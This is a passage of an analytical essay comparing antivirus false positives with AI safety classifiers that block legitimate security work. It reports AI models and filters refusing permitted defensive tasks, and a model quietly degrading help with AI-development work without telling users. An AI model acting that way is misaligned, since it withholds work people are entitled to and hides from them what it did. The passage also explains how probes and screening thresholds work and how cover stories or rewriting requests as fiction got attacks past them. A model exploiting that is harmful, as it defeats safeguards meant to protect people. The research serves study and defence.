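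Security staff could end up like the utility on machine C, because their harmless work attracts more flags and each flag would lower the account's reputation. A provider could reduce this problem by counting only flags that a human reviewer has confirmed, much as Polonium started from files that Symantec's analysts had identified.

New customers would resemble small developers with no record. On the worst days in Microsoft's data, being unknown raised a download's chance of being malware from an average of 1 in 14 to 70%, about a 30-fold increase in the odds. If being new raised the odds of misuse as much, and 1 in 100,000 requests were harmful, a request from a new account would have only a 0.03% chance of being harmful. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false block, blocking becomes worthwhile at 0.1%. Being new might therefore justify sending a customer's request to a second classifier,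 but not refusing it.

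## Records of disputes: how software makers get a wrong verdict corrected

A developer whose program is merely unknown can sign it and wait for its reputation to grow. Waiting may not help if an antivirus product has classified the program as malware, because the verdict usually stands until the vendor changes it. The developer has to work out which company made the mistake and persuade it to review the verdict.

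### Getting a detection removed

When customers tell a small company that they can't run its invoicing program, the company first has to find out what blocked it. The block may come from a customer's employer rather than an antivirus company. In January 2026 Lawrence described in text/plain how an employer can ban a program such as Notepad++ and have Defender enforce the ban. The antivirus engine then blocks the program in what looks like a malware detection, but the threat name includes "EnterpriseBlock". Only the customer's administrator can lift this block.

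If Defender really has classified the program as malware, the developer next uploads the file to VirusTotal to see which other products flag it, then submits it to Microsoft. On the submission form, the developer states what they believe the file is. The form links to instructions for finding the threat name and the version of the definitions, and it accepts files of up to 50 MB. Microsoft asks for the specific file that Defender flagged, because a whole installer package can delay the analysis.

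Microsoft's systems scan a submitted file immediately, so the developer may learn within moments that the latest definitions no longer flag it. Otherwise the file waits for an analyst. According to Microsoft's *Submission guide*, its status changes from "submitted" to "in progress" when an analyst starts work, and to "closed" when the analyst reaches a final verdict. A developer who still disagrees can appeal through a contact form that comes with the result. Microsoft also decides the appeal, and the guide mentions no outside reviewer.

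Microsoft does not promise a response time. Its analysts prioritize files that could affect many computers and business customers with a support contract, who can mark a submission as urgent. This is a sensible way to limit the total harm from false alarms, but it puts a developer with 200 customers near the back of the queue.

Once an analyst confirms a false positive, the correction can reach users quickly, though the wait for an analyst may be much longer. Kaspersky updates its databases every hour. Ivanti, which sells software for managing company computers, says in *Submit Files for Analysis* that the next set of definitions fixes a confirmed false positive and the product then restores the file automatically.

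The developer then starts again with the next vendor, since each has its own form and queue. A new version of the program may be flagged again. If the vendor only added the old file's hash to its allowlist, the new file isn't covered, whereas narrowing the detection rule might protect both. A developer who releases a version every month and has trouble with five vendors could make 60 submissions a year.

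Signing programs consistently reduces this work. In its *Software developer FAQ*, Microsoft explains that a signature helps its researchers recognise where a program came from and apply what they already know. Sometimes they quickly add the program to Microsoft's list of known files or, far less often, add the developer's certificate to a list of trusted publishers.

Some complaints fail because the vendor meant to flag the program. Microsoft classifies an installer as a "software bundler" if it contains instructions to offer another program that Microsoft considers unwanted. Resubmitting the file won't change that verdict, so the developer has to remove the offer or persuade Microsoft that the other program is acceptable.

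### Clearing software before release

Everyone would benefit if vendors found false positives before customers did, but Microsoft does not accept files from developers for a list of known programs or for any scheme to prevent false positives, and it gives no reason. One difficulty with such a scheme is that malware authors could submit files too, so somebody would have to examine every file.

Other companies, including Kaspersky and AVG, still accept software in advance for their allowlists. Each arrangement covers only one vendor's products, so a developer would need a separate one with each vendor.

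The engineering association IEEE tried to solve this with its Clean file Metadata Exchange, which let software makers give many antivirus companies the hashes and other details of clean files, even before publication. It is unclear whether the exchange still operates. In 2018, VirusTotal introduced a service called Monitor, which still appears to be available. Publishers upload their files to a private store, and VirusTotal scans them repeatedly with the latest definitions. If an antivirus product flags a file, VirusTotal alerts both the publisher and the antivirus company. Repeated scanning is useful because a program that no scanner flagged on its release day can match a new signature a month later.

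VirusTotal's earlier trial with Microsoft's catalogue suggests that this approach works well for a large publisher. It is less useful to a developer with one small program who doesn't know the service exists.

### How one vendor's mistake spread to others

VirusTotal can also spread errors. It sends suspicious files to antivirus companies whose products missed them, which helps those companies catch new malware. By 2010 they were receiving tens of thousands of new samples a day and could not examine them all by hand. If ten competitors call a file a trojan, that is a good reason to analyse it, but some vendors apparently added their own detection without doing so.

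In a 2009 test, a German computer magazine created a clean file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded the file to VirusTotal. A few months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file, according to *On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky's research site, Securelist.

Kaspersky repeated the experiment for a press event in Moscow in January 2010. It created 20 clean files, added fake detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times. Within ten days, as many as 14 other companies were detecting the ten files Kaspersky had flagged. Kaspersky's post gives no result for the other ten, which could have shown how many scanners would have flagged such files anyway.

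The antivirus company ESET, whose product had not flagged the files, thought the experiment exaggerated the problem. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) points out that several vendors had detected only one or two of the ten files. At least one product had labelled them "suspicious", and only in its online scanner, which ESET thought was defensible for a short time. Kaspersky conceded that aggressive heuristics probably explained some of the detections. Therefore, 14 is an upper limit on how many companies copied any one verdict.

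Panda, another antivirus company, provided better evidence by accident. In March 2010 it published a harmless file that customers could use to check their connection to its cloud scanner. Panda's own products flagged the file on purpose, to show that the connection worked. Ten days later Kaspersky detected it as Bredolab, an unrelated family of malware. Panda Security's *Automated false positives* records what happened next, and these are some of the entries:

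| Date in 2010 | Scanner | Name it gave the file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 March | Panda | Trj/CI.A |
| 20 March | Kaspersky | Backdoor.Win32.Bredolab.djl |
| 26 March | Fortinet | W32/Bredolab.DJL!tr.bdr |
| 12 April | Quick Heal | Backdoor.Bredolab.djl |
| 5 May | McAfee | Bredolab!j |
| 14 May | PC Tools | Backdoor.Bredolab |

By mid-May another 22 scanners had followed Kaspersky in flagging the file, though some of them came from the same company or shared an engine. Fourteen of the 22 called the file Bredolab. Two companies might independently mistake a harmless file for malware, but they are unlikely to choose the same wrong malware family. Fortinet and Quick Heal also reproduced Kaspersky's suffix "djl". Kaspersky had removed its detection by 3 June, after Panda's complaint, but that did not by itself remove any of the others.

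Boris Sharov, chief executive of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor of Kaspersky, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files immediately, and a week later half of all the products did. Dr.Web had never flagged the files, so the other vendors were not copying its verdict.

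Kaspersky blamed cheap comparative tests. Some testers had hundreds of thousands of samples and no time to check them, so they counted a file as malware if enough scanners flagged it. ESET knew of a test in which four scanners were enough. A vendor that correctly left a harmless file alone would then lose points for missing malware, and could improve its score by copying the error. ESET replied that vendors and testers needed to check their samples, whatever the test method. In a later joint statement, *Cascading false positives*, the two companies agreed that small, properly checked sets of samples give fairer results.

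Sixteen years later, in its March 2026 report on false alarms, AV-Comparatives complained that vendors increasingly assume a file is malware because other products detect it on a multi-scanning service. The report gave no figures for this practice, but it showed that 15 of the 20 products flagged a harmless package called Thinkgrinder. Several of these products share an engine or an owner, so there were fewer than 15 independent mistakes, but at least seven unrelated companies were involved. Panda, which had by far the most false alarms overall, did not flag the package. Copying would explain this pattern, but so would some feature of the package that several engines independently flagged as suspicious.

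This makes a VirusTotal result hard for a developer to interpret, because fifteen apparently independent detections may all stem from one error. The developer must still contact each company separately, and an analyst who sees fourteen other detections may be harder to convince.

### The accusation against Kaspersky

In August 2015 Reuters reported a much more serious allegation. Two former Kaspersky employees, speaking anonymously, said the company had for more than ten years secretly tricked competitors into flagging harmless files, mostly between 2009 and 2013. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets and said Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller rivals for copying.

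According to the two employees, Kaspersky's engineers took an important file found on many computers, inserted malicious code and sent the altered copy anonymously to VirusTotal. Competitors would then write a detection for it. If that detection was broad enough to match the original file too, the competitor's product would quarantine the working original on its customers' computers.

Someone certainly carried out attacks of this kind. In March 2013, many Microsoft customers complained that its antivirus product had quarantined printer code. Dennis Batchelder, who directed the company's malware research, took about six hours to find that the code closely resembled a doctored copy that Microsoft had already classified as malicious. His team later found thousands of other altered files. Avast found doctored network drivers in several language versions. AVG received such files in waves, about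 four times a year for four years, until early 2013. AVG said the waves stopped after it introduced special filters and improved its detection engine.

In its statement, Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and described the 2010 experiment as a single test, which it had made public, with 20 useless files. It said it had been a victim too, and told Reuters that in November 2012 an unknown party had manipulated it into flagging files from the Chinese company Tencent, the Russian company Mail.ru and the games platform Steam. Antivirus companies met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the attacks, but Kaspersky said it was still unclear who was responsible.

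The evidence against Kaspersky is weak. The two employees described a method that matches what Microsoft found, and the company had complained openly about copying, so it had a possible motive. But the employees gave no detailed account of any specific attack, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer code. Anyone could send files to VirusTotal anonymously. Avast's chief operating officer suspected that malware writers were doing it for fun, and Sharov, who had little reason to defend his main Russian competitor, also doubted the story.

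The attacks worked because vendors accepted each other's verdicts and files without enough checking. Batchelder told his staff to concentrate on that weakness rather than look for the culprit. Security executives told Reuters in 2015 that false positives had become much less of a problem, partly because companies were relying less on competitors' verdicts.

### When a software maker can sue

A developer who cannot get a vendor to correct a verdict might sue. In the United States, the main obstacle is section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Congress wanted to encourage software that would let parents block pornography, so it protected companies from liability for giving people the technical means to restrict access to certain material. This includes obscene, violent and harassing material, as well as anything the provider or user considers "otherwise objectionable".

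The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, applied this to antivirus software in *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009). Zango offered free videos and games to people who agreed to see advertisements, and Kaspersky's product classified its programs as adware. Zango complained that customers couldn't install them even if they clicked "Allow", because Kaspersky's product then showed a second warning and blocked access. It said that products from McAfee, Symantec and Webroot let customers ignore the warning.

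The court ruled that Kaspersky was immune even if its product gave customers no way to override the verdict. Dissatisfied customers could uninstall the product and buy a less restrictive one. Zango had failed to argue in time that its software was not "objectionable", so the court did not decide how much discretion a vendor had. A win would have come too late for Zango anyway. The law professor Eric Goldman noted in *Anti-Spyware Company Protected by 47 USC 230(c)(2)* that the company had shut down a few months earlier.

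One of the judges, Raymond Fisher, agreed with the result but worried that a vendor could use this immunity to block its competitors. If a product blocked a competitor's software without customers knowing, they would have no reason to switch products or complain.

Ten years later, the same court heard a dispute between two competing makers of security software, Malwarebytes and Enigma. For eight years neither had flagged the other's programs. In late 2016 Malwarebytes widened its definition of a "potentially unwanted program" to include programs that users did not seem to like, and its product then began to quarantine Enigma's two most popular programs. Malwarebytes argued that the programs frightened people into believing their computers were at risk. Enigma called that a pretext and sued in early 2017.

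In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019), two of the three judges held that section 230 does not protect a company that blocks a competitor's software for anticompetitive reasons. They reasoned that Congress wanted to promote competition between filtering products, and that customers would not expect their security software to block something useful just to hurt a rival. The third judge, Johnnie Rawlinson, objected that the law contains no exception for competitors and that only Congress could add one. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

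Malwarebytes could still win the case without immunity, and the district court soon dismissed it again because it treated the labels as opinions, which cannot count as false advertising. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit partly disagreed, holding that a security company makes a claim of fact that a court can test when it calls a competitor's program "malicious" or a "threat". "Potentially unwanted program" remained an opinion, as the law professor Rebecca Tushnet explained in *The fact/opinion divide* (2023).

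Malwarebytes then argued that a scan result is not an advertisement, but in June 2024 the district court refused to dismiss the case on that ground. Tushnet describes the reasoning in *Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?* (2024). Most Malwarebytes users had the free version, according to Enigma, and the word "threat" appeared beside an upgrade button. Enigma also said that customers had cancelled orders and that it had received hundreds of complaints, some from customers who thought the labels meant its programs were malware. By the time of the ruling, the case had lasted more than seven years, and no court had decided whether the labels were false or whether Malwarebytes had meant to harm a competitor.

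Goldman, who had supported Malwarebytes in a brief to the court, argues in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law* that vendors will now avoid flagging other security products even when they should. The dissenting judge in 2023 had a similar fear and warned of "a chilling message" to security companies, as Eslinger (2023) reported in *9th Circ. Revives Lanham Act Suit As Dissent Raises Red Flag*. The concern is reasonable because some malware pretends to be antivirus software. But without any exception, a vendor could quarantine a competitor's products for commercial reasons and never have to justify it in court. Under the 2023 ruling, vendors can reduce their legal risk by calling a doubtful program "potentially unwanted" and reserving "malicious" for cases they can prove. That may not be enough if they also quarantine the program, because Enigma's claim for interference with its business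 survived as well.

None of this helps the maker of the invoicing program much. The maker doesn't compete with the antivirus company, so it would struggle to show that the company had an anticompetitive motive, and *Zango* probably still protects the company. Even Enigma, which had a direct competitor to sue and enough money for years of litigation, had won only the right to continue its lawsuit.

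### Why complaints to vendors often work

In practice, developers depend on the antivirus vendors' own dispute procedures, which work fairly well for technical reasons. The product names each detection, so the developer and the analyst can discuss the same rule. The developer can send the exact file, and the analyst can scan it with the same definitions and get the same result. A correction then reaches every customer through normal updates, including people who never complained. A user disputing an AI classifier's verdict may have none of these advantages, especially if the block depended on a long private conversation.

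Vendors also have an incentive to listen. AV-Comparatives notes that a single customer report can create a lot of engineering and support work, so a vendor saves money by removing a bad rule before more people encounter it. Most people whose antivirus product blocks an unfamiliar program would probably just delete it, but the program's publisher loses sales with every false alarm and will keep complaining on behalf of all its customers.

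Relying on reports to correct false alarms works best for popular software. A false alarm on a widely used program produces many reports within hours and the vendor reviews it first, while one on a program with 50 users may produce no reports. The small developer has to discover the problem, pay for a signing certificate, write to each vendor and check every new release. The antivirus company pays the analyst who reviews the file but doesn't compensate the developer for customers lost during the wait.

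## Controlled experiments: AI models and classifiers on security requests

Outsiders can seldom check whether an AI provider was right to block a long private conversation. Researchers therefore test with requests they have already judged harmless, much as antivirus laboratories test with files they know are clean.

In *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) at Meta tested models on 750 harmless security prompts that a model could mistake for malicious ones. Most of the models refused fewer than 15% of the prompts, but Meta's own CodeLlama-70B refused 70%. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to answer about 4%, OpenAI's o4-mini 7.5% and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B 22.5%. The two teams detected refusals differently, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

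Both studies measured refusals by the model itself. Google DeepMind has published a detailed test of the separate classifiers that screen a model's traffic.

### How Google's probe works

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes designed to detect cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Like the probe in Anthropic's weapons screening, they use the main model's activations, which are numbers it has already computed to represent the text at each token. Running a probe on these activations costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a second language model process the prompt.

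The simplest kind of probe averages its score over every token. That works badly when someone hides a short attack in a huge amount of code, because the attack hardly changes the average. In Google's tests, such a probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. The probe that the researchers selected looks at ten consecutive tokens at a time and keeps the highest result:

$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

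Here $v_j$ is a learned score for token *j*, and $\alpha_j$ is a learned weight for how much that token matters. The full version combines ten sets of these weights. It missed only 3% of the attacks in long prompts.

The researchers tested harmless prompts in separate groups. The ordinary prompts came from real coding traffic. Cybersecurity experts put together the short hard negatives, which include questions about how past break-ins worked, requests to review code for flaws, and questions from people learning security. The multi-turn hard negatives are artificial conversations that stay on the topic of security but never become malicious.

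### What the error weights favour

The researchers chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of the error rates. False positives on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5 and false positives on hard negatives 2. The researchers wanted almost no false positives on ordinary prompts but accepted occasional ones on hard negatives.

The weight of 2 counts errors against security staff more heavily than it seems to, because it applies to a rate and hard negatives are probably a small part of traffic. If they made up 1% of harmless prompts, one wrongly flagged hard negative would add about four times as much to the weighted error as one wrongly flagged ordinary prompt. But the weight did not affect the threshold, because the validation data contained no hard negatives. It only affected the final score that the researchers used to compare classifiers.

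The table gives the results for the selected probe and for the same kind of probe with a weight of 1 on missed attacks. The last two columns are for Gemini models that read the prompt and give a verdict.

| Error | Selected probe | Probe with less weight on misses | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False positives, ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
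| False positives, short hard negatives | 6.7% | 2.0% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| False positives, multi-turn hard negatives | 11.5% | 1.6% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 16.7% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Missed multi-turn attacks | 26.3% | 39.4% | 13.5% | 20.9% |

The selected probe flagged short hard negatives about ten times as often as ordinary prompts, but the size of that gap is uncertain. The published false positive rates, 6.7% for short hard negatives and 11.5% for multi-turn ones, are consistent with test sets of 149 and 61 examples. That would mean only ten and seven false positives, so the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

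Putting less weight on misses reduced false positives on short hard negatives by more than two thirds, but the probe then missed nearly twice as many short attacks. The researchers had used that weighting first and abandoned it because it let too many attacks through. Someone who cared more about the work of security staff could reasonably have kept it.

The probe was also weak against disguised requests. It missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Accepting more false positives therefore gave only limited protection against a determined attacker.

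### Two-stage screening

At a false positive rate of 0.7%, a programmer who sent 100 ordinary prompts a day would have one wrongly flagged every day or two. That is too many for a classifier that blocks requests by itself, so it makes sense to get a second opinion on doubtful cases.

In Google's two-stage design, a prompt goes to the larger model only if the probe's score falls between the two thresholds. To choose the thresholds, the researchers started with a system that sends every prompt to the larger model. They then gradually let the probe handle the prompts with the lowest and highest scores, where it is most confident. At each step, they chose the end that would add the least error per larger-model call saved.

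Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received about 8% of prompts, produced a lower weighted error than using either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. A cheaper version of the combination still outperformed Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually made the results worse, presumably because Flash's answer replaced the probe's when the probe was right.

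The two classifiers evidently make partly different mistakes, so the second check helps overall. It is less clear that security staff would benefit, because Flash wrongly flagged short hard negatives about twice as often as the probe did, and the published comparison combines all the error rates into one figure.

The two thresholds also leave some mistakes without a second check. If a malware analyst's harmless prompt scores above the upper threshold, the system blocks it immediately, and an attack that scores below the lower threshold never reaches Flash. Anthropic's screening for weapons-related requests avoids the first problem because its lighter classifier can only pass a suspicious exchange to the next stage. A provider that wants fewer false positives should probably copy that part of Anthropic's design, even though this means running more second checks.

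The researchers tried eight alternatives to the larger model's original instructions. Some reduced misses and others reduced false positives, but none reduced both.

### When both requests concern the same topic

Google's probe had hard negatives in its training data. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested probes trained only on harmful requests and everyday harmless ones.

The main test used 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one harmless request on the same topic in similar wording. For example, one user might want to adapt a malicious program for an attack, while another wants to analyse it after a break-in. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them. Schwarz trained probes on five open-weight models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of a separate set of harmful requests.

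On new requests of the broad kind, the probes ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 99% of the time. On the pairs, they still caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

The probes detected some of the difference in purpose, scoring the harmful request higher in 83% to 93% of pairs. But a classifier needs a single threshold for all topics. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 9 and 8 in one pair, and 6 and 5 in another. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful 6 also blocks the harmless 8. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds from similar pairs, the average of the two error rates was 23% to 33%.

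Three other types of classifier, trained on the same broad data, made the opposite mistake. They blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests in the pairs but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

The same probes that blocked most of the harmless requests in the pairs flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest, a standard set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. A provider could therefore do very well on a well-known test of false positives and still block most legitimate work on sensitive topics. Schwarz also trained two simple classifiers that used only the frequency of words and letter sequences. They ranked 98% to 99% of comparisons correctly on the broad test, almost as well as the probes, which shows that a classifier can score well on an easy test from vocabulary alone. On the pairs, they were little better than chance.

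The pairs are artificial, one person labelled them, and the models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a deployed classifier would make these mistakes. They are better evidence that training on obviously harmful and obviously harmless requests is not enough.

### Which defensive tasks models refused

Campbell and colleagues analysed 2,390 legitimate prompts from defenders at the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. They used three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

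The models refused 12.2% of the prompts. Claude refused most often, at 19.5%, and Llama least often, at 6.6%. The differences between tasks were larger:

| Task | Share refused |
| --- | --- |
| System hardening (making a computer harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the others. The words only partly explained the refusals. A classifier that used a numerical representation of each prompt's meaning predicted refusals much better than one that only checked for such words and for claims of authorisation. The models seem to have responded to how close a prompt was in meaning to harmful material.

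Campbell and colleagues used text patterns to identify refusals and counted vague, generic advice as refusals, so the 12.2% includes some replies that a student might have found partly useful. They also used keywords to sort prompts by task. Most of their comparisons are correlations, and students may have written different kinds of prompts for different tasks. The refusals came from old models, not from separate classifiers like those that now screen requests.

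Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence that does cover those classifiers in *CyberDualEval*. They gave ten models 430 pieces of software with known vulnerabilities and made three separate requests about each one: first to find and explain a flaw, then to write a proof of concept showing that the flaw is real (for instance by crashing the program), and finally to write an exploit that achieves an attacker's goal, such as running commands on the target.

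Three security experts rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how much work an attacker would still need to do. An overlong folder name that only crashes the text editor Notepad++ is at level 1, while an input that lets the attacker run any command is at level 4. Saebo and colleagues counted all 430 analysis requests and the 157 proofs of concept at levels 1 and 2 as safe, and the other 703 requests as risky.

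Five of the seven closed models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, refused every risky request. They also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones, including every request for a proof of concept at levels 1 and 2. GPT-6 Astra refused the fewest safe requests, and only five of the 430 requests for analysis. It behaved almost as if it followed a fixed rule of allowing analysis and refusing everything else. Claude Opus 5.5 also refused about half of the analysis requests.

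The other two closed models were more permissive but hardly better at telling safe requests from risky ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the lower-risk proofs of concept (93%) than of the higher-risk ones (76%). GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the lower-risk ones and 13% of the higher-risk ones. The three open-weight models refused almost nothing, and completed about 60% of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check.

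Provider filters, including automatic switches to another model, accounted for 99.5% of refusals on the closed models. Some of these filters acted very late. Opus 4.8 processed an average of 247,000 tokens before a refusal, so an honest user could lose a lot of work. In 12 refused runs, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already saved a working proof of concept or exploit, so a late block can also fail to stop an attacker.

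The line between safe and risky is partly a matter of opinion. Two experts gave the same rating only 52.5% of the time, although they agreed on whether a request was safe in 82.4% of comparisons. Saebo and colleagues ran each request only once per model. They expected a model to refuse every exploit request, so the benchmark counts a refusal as correct even if the user is an authorised penetration tester.

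### Claims of authorisation

Campbell and colleagues found that honest users did not seem to avoid false positives by explaining who they were. Models refused 21.8% of prompts with phrases such as "I'm on the blue team", meaning the defenders, compared with 11.6% of prompts without them. Attackers often make false claims of this kind, so the models may have learned to treat them as a warning sign.

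Another explanation is that students mentioned their authorisation when they were about to ask for something sensitive. To test this, the researchers removed the claims from refused prompts and resubmitted them. The refusal rate for that group of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is stronger evidence than the original comparison, but some of the fall could come from asking again, since a model may answer a request it refused before.

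The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, was for prompts that combined a claim of authorisation with attack-related words. The published percentages suggest that this group had only about ten prompts, so the figure is very weak evidence.

Saebo and colleagues tested the effect more directly by adding the same introductions to identical requests. In each introduction, the user claimed to be a student doing a lab assignment, a security engineer reproducing a reported flaw, a penetration tester with written authorisation or a researcher running a benchmark. Five models received each version of 50 tasks, which gave 73 safe and 77 risky requests.

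Three of the models hardly changed their behaviour. Opus 5.5 accepted 39 of the safe requests without an introduction, but only 27 to 37 with one, depending on the version. GPT-5.6 Terra became more permissive with risky requests, refusing 42 of the 77 without an introduction and 16 to 39 with one. Small changes could be chance, but the drops from 39 to 27 and from 42 to 16 are large for tests of this size.

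A provider would want neither reaction. Opus 5.5 penalised honest users for explaining themselves, while Terra gave more help to anyone who typed a short cover story. Terra's response would be reasonable if the story were true, but the model could not check whether it was.

### How far context can help

In all these experiments, the systems identified the subject of a request more reliably than its purpose. As Schwarz points out, a probe receives only the text, not the user's intent or authorisation. Researchers face the same problem when they label test data. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that a classifier assigned an intent to each prompt from the wording alone, and gives "exploit this buffer overflow" as a prompt whose label is subjective. The classifier tended to be cautious and labelled some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious.

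Text contains some evidence of purpose, and better training can help a classifier use it. When Schwarz trained classifiers on some of the pairs and tested them on others, the average of the two error rates fell to between 4% and 11%. The classifiers also worked fairly well on two other collections of pairs. But part of this improvement came from differences in wording. Classifiers based only on word and letter frequencies reached error rates of 12% to 16% after the same training. An attacker who copied the phrasing of the harmless requests would probably get past a classifier trained this way more often than the harmful requests in these tests did.

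Liu and colleagues reduced false refusals by training the model itself. They taught a 14-billion-parameter model to reason through safety rules, then rewarded it for avoiding harmful replies and for answering basic security questions. The model answered 97.9% of Meta's harmless prompts, up from 90.1%. When it was asked for help with attacks, the share of safe replies fell from 99.1% to 96.2% on one test and rose slightly on another, so the model may have become a little too willing to help. The same starting model answered only 26.3% of the harmless prompts when trained with an older safety method.

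A model can also have good reason to change its answer based on a request's stated purpose. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to search a company's cloud storage for files of passwords, download them and delete the access logs. Three leading models refused the request when its introduction was openly malicious but complied when it had a different introduction. The refusals were correct, but an attacker can avoid them by leaving out the malicious introduction.

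*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) extends this kind of comparison into a benchmark with benign, dual-use and malicious versions of each task. One of its measures is the lower of a model's scores on the benign and dual-use versions, so a model cannot make up for poor help with dual-use requests by doing well on benign ones.

Context is more useful when it comes from someone other than the person making the request. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the correct verdict depends on what an organisation has set up an AI agent to do. A request to take apart a suspicious program might be normal for a malware analysis agent but abusive for a billing assistant. This works if the organisation's description is trustworthy. An attacker with an account could claim that their own agent analyses malware, so the AI provider would still need to know who its customers are.

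Linder and colleagues suggest relying less on a request's purpose and more on what the reply would enable. In their framework, they consider how much of an attack the model would carry out, how much damage the attack could do and how much expertise it requires. They also consider how much the reply would help defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests. A classifier would have to estimate all this automatically, but so far human experts have done the rating.

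Saebo and colleagues found that at least one of these properties has measurable effects. They gave two open-weight models a proof of concept and asked them to turn it into an exploit. At level 4, this raised successes from 15 to 26 out of 27 for a DeepSeek model and from 21 to 26 for Xiaomi's MiMo. At level 3, successes rose from 14 to 17 out of 24 for the DeepSeek model and from 11 to 18 for MiMo. The researchers saw the main jump in usefulness to an attacker between levels 2 and 3.

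A provider could therefore allow proofs of concept at levels 1 and 2 for everyone without guessing the user's purpose. That would help a developer who needs to reproduce a crash before fixing it. The provider would still refuse a penetration tester who needs a working exploit, unless it had confirmed the tester's identity and authorisation outside the prompt.

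## Deployment reports: AI safeguards that blocked legitimate security work

In an experiment, researchers choose the requests and count every refusal. Once a model is on sale, most of the evidence comes from the company that runs the classifiers and from users whose work was interrupted. Users can describe their own blocks in detail but don't know how common such blocks are, and the company, which has data on all its traffic, chooses which figures to publish. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

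### The launch of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Everyone else got Fable 5, whose classifiers passed flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic made the safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch. It knew this would frustrate users, but it wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available. Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, said it was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Opus 4.8 could therefore end up handling some legitimate scientific or security work.

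Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback to another model. The figure came from early data and covered all users, including people who never asked about security. At one fallback per 20 sessions, someone with ten sessions a week would have had one about every two weeks. The average is a poor guide to how often security staff had fallbacks. If 1% of sessions were security work, all of them could have involved a fallback without the overall rate exceeding 5%.

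Security researchers complained within a day. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force wrote that Fable rejected anything even indirectly related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post, according to InternetUA's *Блокує безпечні промпти. Кіберфахівці оцінили роботу ШІ-моделі Fable від Anthropic* (2026). Matt Suiche of the startup Tolmo said that asking for secure code was enough to get "downgraded", according to TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable had sent routine incident response and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8.

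These are anecdotes from people trying out a new model, and none published a count. But they all describe a classifier that reacted more to a request's subject than to its purpose, as Schwarz's probes did in the laboratory. Suiche guessed that the filter worked by keywords, but thought it reasonable to start with strict limits and relax them later.

Benchmark results provide somewhat better evidence. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so the score reflected Opus 4.8's performance, which readers could not have known from the score alone.

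### Safeguards that users could not see

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that made the model's help less effective, without telling the user, if it identified a request as work on developing leading AI models. Anthropic had disclosed this in the system card, a long document about the model's abilities and tests. Goldman (2026) reported that, after an outcry, Anthropic abandoned the secrecy within two days of the launch.

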